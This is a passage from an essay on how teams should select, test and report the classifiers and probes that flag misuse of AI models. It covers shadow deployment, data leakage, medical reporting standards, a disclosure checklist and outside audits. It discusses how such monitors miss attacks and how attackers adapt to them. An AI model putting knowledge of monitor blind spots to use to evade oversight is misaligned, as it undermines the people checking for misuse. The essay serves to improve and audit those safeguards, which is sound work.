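| Two stages, no probe | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 | 0.050% |

The final system had the lowest rate, but its interval includes the rates of all the others. Even if it were no better than the previous generation, it would have about a 15% chance of accounting for so few of the 14 vulnerabilities found in the two systems. The true uncertainty is larger, because attempts by the same person are related, and the company changed half the questions and raised the rewards between campaigns. There is much stronger evidence that the final system needs less computation. It used about an eighth as much as the two-stage system without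 a probe.

### What shadow deployment can measure

In a shadow deployment, a classifier scores real traffic and records what it would have flagged, without affecting users. Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system this way on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. It flagged 0.05% of exchanges, half the 0.1% rate they had used for calibration on WildChat. A threshold set on public conversations therefore gives only a rough idea of the flag rate in production.

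The paper compares its 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported. But its own version of the previous-generation design had a refusal rate of only 0.073% in production, so the new design accounts for little of the drop.

Reviewers can learn a lot about a classifier's false alarms from its flag rate, even without labels, because nearly all traffic is benign. If one exchange in 100,000 is harmful and the classifier flags 50 in 100,000, at most 2% of its alarms can be correct, and its false positive rate is almost the same as its flag rate. Reviewers can check these estimates by reading a random sample of the flagged exchanges.

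Developers should also calculate the false-alarm rate separately for different groups of users. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the larger classifiers did. If 1% of traffic were about biology and all the false alarms came from that traffic, an overall rate of 0.05% would mean a rate of 5% for users asking about biology.

Developers can also use unlabelled traffic to reset a threshold after retraining, by choosing the score that 0.05% of exchanges exceed. This restores the alarm rate but can't restore a detector's ability to tell attacks from harmless use. Abbasi and colleagues reset thresholds using 200 unlabelled sessions from a domain whose tools the detectors had not seen in training. At an assumed attack rate of 2%, one neural network then caught only 12% to 27% of attacks.

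Shadow deployment can't measure missed misuse, because nobody has labelled the exchanges the classifier let through. In the example at the start of this section, the classifier misses one harmful exchange per million. Reviewers who read 10,000 random unflagged exchanges would have about a 1% chance of finding one. If they found none, they could only conclude that the classifier misses fewer than about 300 per million. Since it catches nine per million, its true positive rate could still be as low as 3%.

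Reviewers can find missed misuse more efficiently by reading exchanges that scored just below the threshold or that a different classifier flagged. Neither method finds misuse that every classifier scored as harmless, so estimates of the detection rate still depend on test sets of known attacks. Because attackers adapt to the classifier they face, estimates from any fixed test set are too high.

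## What a report on a selected classifier should disclose

Readers can judge how far to trust a published detection rate only if the team explains how it chose and tested the classifier. The rate alone doesn't show whether the team tried one probe or 43,200, or whether it used the test set once or fifty times.

### Errors that readers cannot see

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected reviews that had found data leakage affecting 294 papers in 17 fields. Data leakage means that a model's test score benefits from information the model would not have in real use. The first version of the survey, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, gave 329 papers. By May 2024, the running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*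 page had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields.

These totals don't show how common leakage is, because the survey looked for reviews that had found errors. Some individual reviews do give a rate. One review of 41 genomics papers found pitfalls in 23, and the leakage it identified was feature selection on all the data. A review in computer security, which is closer to misuse detection, found pitfalls of some kind in all 30 papers.

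Kapoor and Narayanan sort leakage into eight types. The examples for probes in the table are invented.

| Type of leakage | How a probe team could cause it |
|---|---|
| No separate test set | Scoring a probe on its training prompts |
| Preprocessing on all the data | Copying harmful prompts to balance the classes, then splitting the data |
| Feature selection on all the data | Ranking SAE features on every labelled prompt |
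| Duplicates | Leaving copies of one prompt in both the training and test sets |
| Illegitimate features | Using the fact that a moderator later banned the account |
| Training on the future | Training on September's jailbreaks and testing on June's |
| Related examples on both sides | Splitting one tester's prompts between the training and test sets |
| Unrepresentative test set | Dropping borderline prompts because the labellers disagreed about them |

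The last example resembles an autism-prediction study in the survey that left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose. No type specifically covers picking the best of many candidates by test score, but doing so breaks the general rule behind the first four types, that test data must play no part in building the model.

Kapoor and Narayanan then rechecked papers on predicting civil wars. Four, all in leading political science journals, had reported that complex models, such as random forests, were far better than logistic regression, a method decades older. One paper had filled in missing values using the training and test data together, two had reused a dataset with the missing values already filled in, and the fourth had used predictors that were stand-ins for civil war. With the errors corrected, the complex models were not substantially better than logistic regression.

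Kapoor and Narayanan needed the code and data to find these errors, because nobody could have found them by reading the papers. A claim that a new probe architecture beats logistic regression is the same kind of claim, and it is even harder for outsiders to check when the prompts are secret.

### What existing standards require

Four recent standards cover how researchers select and validate predictive models, and three of them come from medicine. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items to report about any model that predicts a patient's diagnosis or outcome. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) covers diagnostic tests that use AI. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) has 34 questions for judging a medical prediction model and the evidence for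 its performance. *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) lists 32 items for any science that uses machine learning.

The table lists the items on selection and validation that carry over to safety classifiers.

| Requirement | Items | Equivalent for a safety classifier |
|---|---|---|
| How the researchers chose the initial predictors, and any selection before model building | TRIPOD+AI 9a | Which layers, token positions and SAE features entered the pool, and any filter the team applied first |
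| All model-building steps, including tuning | TRIPOD+AI 12c; REFORMS 5d, 5e | How the team chose the final probe, its seed and its penalty |
| Every building step repeated inside cross-validation | PROBAST+AI 4.6 | Selection of features and settings within each fold |
| Evidence against leakage between training and test data | PROBAST+AI 4.5; REFORMS 6a, 6b | Near-duplicates, templates and authors kept on one side of the split |
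| Numbers of examples and events in each analysis | TRIPOD+AI 21 | Harmful and benign prompts used for training, choosing and testing |
| The cutoff and the reason for it | TRIPOD+AI 15; STARD-AI 15c | The alarm threshold and the data that determined it |
| Differences between development and test data | TRIPOD+AI 16; STARD-AI 29 | Sources, dates, languages and prompt lengths |
| Performance with intervals | TRIPOD+AI 23a; STARD-AI 31; REFORMS 7b | Error rates with intervals, overall and for groups of users |
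| Appropriate baselines | REFORMS 5f | Simpler classifiers, tuned with the same care |
| Protocol and registration | TRIPOD+AI 18c, 18d; STARD-AI 36, 37 | The dated plan |

The wording of two checklist items is worth copying. TRIPOD+AI requires researchers who had no protocol or registration to say so. *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* requires authors to distinguish cutoffs they specified in advance from exploratory ones.

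Other medical items, such as the treatments patients received, have no counterpart. But people who label prompts should follow the same rule as people who judge medical outcomes, and not see the predictors or the test result.

Moons and colleagues also distinguish the quality of a model's development, which affects how well the model works, from the risk of bias, which concerns whether its reported performance is accurate. A reported score can be accurate even if the probe uses a badly chosen layer, or inflated even if the probe is excellent.

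REFORMS may not strictly apply to safety classifiers. Kapoor and colleagues exclude commercial prediction systems, partly because a company can often easily check whether its predictions came true. A company can't easily check for misuse that its classifier missed, so the test report matters more for a safety classifier than for a system that predicts ad clicks.

None of the four standards has an item for how many candidates a team compared or how many times it used its test set. Both numbers matter a lot when a team can train thousands of probes in an afternoon.

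### A disclosure list

A report on a selected safety classifier should therefore include:

1. The candidate pool: how many features, layers, architectures, seeds and settings the team tried, including those in abandoned experiments, and how it narrowed them down. A rough count is good enough. Doubling the pool from 480 to 960 raises the limit on the winner's excess by only about 5%.
2. Every choice the team made with data, and which data it used for each. This includes choices about labels, exclusions and the metric.
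3. The split rules: the size, sources and dates of each set, what the team kept together, and how it searched for duplicates.
4. The number of times anyone scored anything on the test set, what they learned, and what they changed afterwards. Probes for earlier language models count too.
5. The rule for setting the alarm threshold, and the examples used to set it.
6. The chosen classifier's validation and test scores, side by side.
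7. Results for each source, with the number of prompts, including at least one source that played no part in training or selection.
8. Intervals for every error rate, calculated in a way that allows for related prompts.
9. Results for simple baselines, such as logistic regression on averaged activations and a classifier based on word counts, tuned on the same data.
10. Departures from the plan, with dates and reasons, or a statement that there was no plan.

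Most of this fits on a page. The fourth item is the hardest to reconstruct afterwards, so the team needs to start logging before it first uses the test set.

### One result, reported twice

Suppose a team builds a probe to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. It could announce the result like this:

> Our probe detects cyber misuse with an AUC of 0.97. On held-out prompts, it catches 91% of harmful requests while flagging only 1% of harmless ones. It clearly outperforms a keyword filter.

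Or it could write this:

> We trained 480 linear probes (32 layers, three token positions, five penalty strengths) and chose the one with the highest AUC on 100 harmful and 100 benign validation prompts. Its AUC was 0.97 on those prompts and 0.94 (95% interval 0.92 to 0.96) on the test set, which we used once. We set the threshold to flag 1% of a separate set of 5,000 benign prompts. On the test set, the probe flagged 26 of 2,000 benign prompts (1.3%; 0.9% to 1.9%) and caught 148 of 200 harmful ones (74%; 67% to 80%). It caught 127 of 150 from the two sources we had trained on (85%; 78% to 90%) and 21 of 50 from a source we had left out (42%; 28% to 57%). A word-count classifier, tuned on the same prompts and with its threshold set the same way, caught 118 of 200 (59%; 52% to 66%). No two prompts in our data share an author or a template. Our plan listed two token positions, and we added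 the third after seeing validation results. The probe failed the plan's requirement of at least 80% detection. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, fewer than 1% of the probe's alarms will be correct.

Every statement in the short version could be true. The team did measure an AUC of 0.97, but it was the highest of 480 AUCs measured on the same 200 prompts. The team kept those prompts out of training but used them for selection, and "held-out" can mean either that prompts were kept out of training only or that they were kept out of both. The longer version gives both scores, so readers can see the drop.

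The team's claim about false alarms depends on a single prompt, because the team set the threshold to flag one of the 100 benign validation prompts. By the earlier calculation, such a threshold flags about 2% of new benign prompts on average, so the 91% was probably measured at a looser threshold than the team claims. In the longer version, the team sets the threshold using 5,000 other prompts and reports the false-alarm rate it then measured.

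The short version omits sources, so readers can't see the most important result, which is that the probe misses more than half the attacks from the source left out of training. The overall rate of 74% is also partly arbitrary, because that source supplied a quarter of the harmful test prompts. If it had supplied half, the overall rate would have been about 63%. The two separate rates are more useful than any average, although results from a single new source are weak evidence of how the probe will do on the next one.

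A keyword filter is an easy baseline to beat, but the probe still has a respectable 15-point lead over a tuned word-count classifier. The team added the extra token position before the test, so it did no harm to the test score, but readers should know that the search was wider than planned and that the team missed the pass mark it had set. The estimate for real traffic gives operators a reason not to ban users on the strength of an alarm.

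### What developers disclose

The papers behind deployed classifiers already contain much of this information. Kramár and colleagues report the size of their search for a Gemini probe. They also handled a change of plan well by publishing results under both the old and new metrics. Cunningham and colleagues give enough counts for readers to calculate intervals.

However, readers can't always tell which data influenced which choices. That uncertainty is behind the earlier doubts about the Gemini validation prompts, Anthropic's default probe and the thresholds behind its 95% blocking rate. The developers could settle each doubt with one sentence.

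A relative figure such as Anthropic's 85% drop in diverted biology requests shows only how much less the revised classifier interferes. To judge the trade-off, readers also need the share of harmful requests that the old and new versions each caught on the same prompts.

### Do checklists improve papers?

Some evidence suggests that reporting checklists and guidelines improve disclosure. Kapoor and colleagues report that about half of the papers submitted in 2018 to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, came with the code and data needed to reproduce the results. In 2019 the organisers introduced a checklist that recommended sharing code and data, and the proportion rose to over 75%. McGenity, Bossuyt and Treanor (2022), in *Reporting of Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Pathology Abstracts*, likewise say that evidence suggests reporting guidelines can make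 papers more complete, especially when researchers know about them.

The NeurIPS figures compare one year with the next, so other changes could explain part of the rise. They also measure whether authors shared their code, not whether their scores were right. Shared code still lets other people find errors, as the civil war papers show.

In medicine, reporting has stayed poor despite many years of checklists. The first version of TRIPOD appeared in 2015, yet Collins and colleagues still cite a long series of reviews that found key details missing. *Reporting of prognostic clinical prediction models based on machine learning methods* finds the same problem in cancer research. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia* omits a full assessment with the new version of PROBAST because many studies did not report leakage safeguards, tuning or thresholds, so the answers would mostly have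 shown missing information rather than demonstrated bias.

Poor reporting after a checklist is published doesn't prove that the checklist failed, because reporting might have been worse without it, and many authors may never have used it. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) presents a scoring system for comparing the completeness of model reporting across fields, which could help to show whether a checklist improves reporting.

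A team can fill in a checklist sincerely and still be wrong. Researchers who don't realise that they selected features on all the data will write that they kept the test set separate. Kapoor and Narayanan try to reduce this risk with "model info sheets", which require researchers to argue precisely why each type of leakage is absent. They believe the sheets would have exposed the errors in all the civil war papers. That seems plausible, since someone who has to explain how they filled in missing values is likely to look at the code again. But Kapoor and Narayanan haven't shown that researchers who fill in the sheets make fewer mistakes.

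### Secrecy and outside audits

Safety teams have more reason than most scientists to keep their test data secret. Harmful test prompts may contain dangerous details, and attackers could use a published set to practise getting past the classifier. Developers of later language models might also train on the prompts, which would spoil them as a test.

This justifies withholding the prompts but very few of the items on the disclosure list. An attacker gains almost nothing from learning that a team compared 480 probes, used its test set once or set its threshold on 5,000 benign prompts. Results by source are the main exception, because they could show which kind of attack works best. A team could publish those results under neutral labels such as "source C" and give descriptions of the sources only to people it trusts.

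When researchers can't release private data, Kapoor and colleagues suggest publishing a synthetic imitation. This works less well for harmful prompts, because an imitation realistic enough to reproduce the result might be just as dangerous as the original. Researchers can often publish the benign prompts they wrote or commissioned themselves, so outsiders can check part of the false positive rate.

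Promises to share data on request are unreliable. Kapoor and colleagues cite a study of 1,792 papers whose authors had made this promise. The authors did not provide the data for 1,669 of those papers (93%).

An outside auditor could verify what the team can't publish. The auditor would receive the prompts, the code, the dated plan and the test-set log, and would then:

- recalculate every published error rate and interval;
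- search for duplicates and shared authors across the split;
- rerun the selection with shuffled labels, to see how high a useless probe would score;
- compare the plan with what the team did;
- publish a short statement of what they checked and what they found.

This goes further than holding the test prompts externally because it covers the selection as well as the final score, but it depends on good records. STARD-AI has an item on whether a system's outputs are stored and auditable, and a probe team would need stored, auditable records of its experiments. An auditor can't count probes that someone trained, rejected and deleted, so the training software should log every run automatically.

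Audits also take a lot of work. Liu and Salganik, who edited a journal issue on predicting children's life outcomes, tried to reproduce the results of all 12 papers before publication. After 13 months and dozens of emails with the authors, the editors succeeded for seven. Even installing the right software versions was difficult. A company can make an auditor's job much easier by supplying a single script that regenerates every number in its report, as REFORMS recommends.
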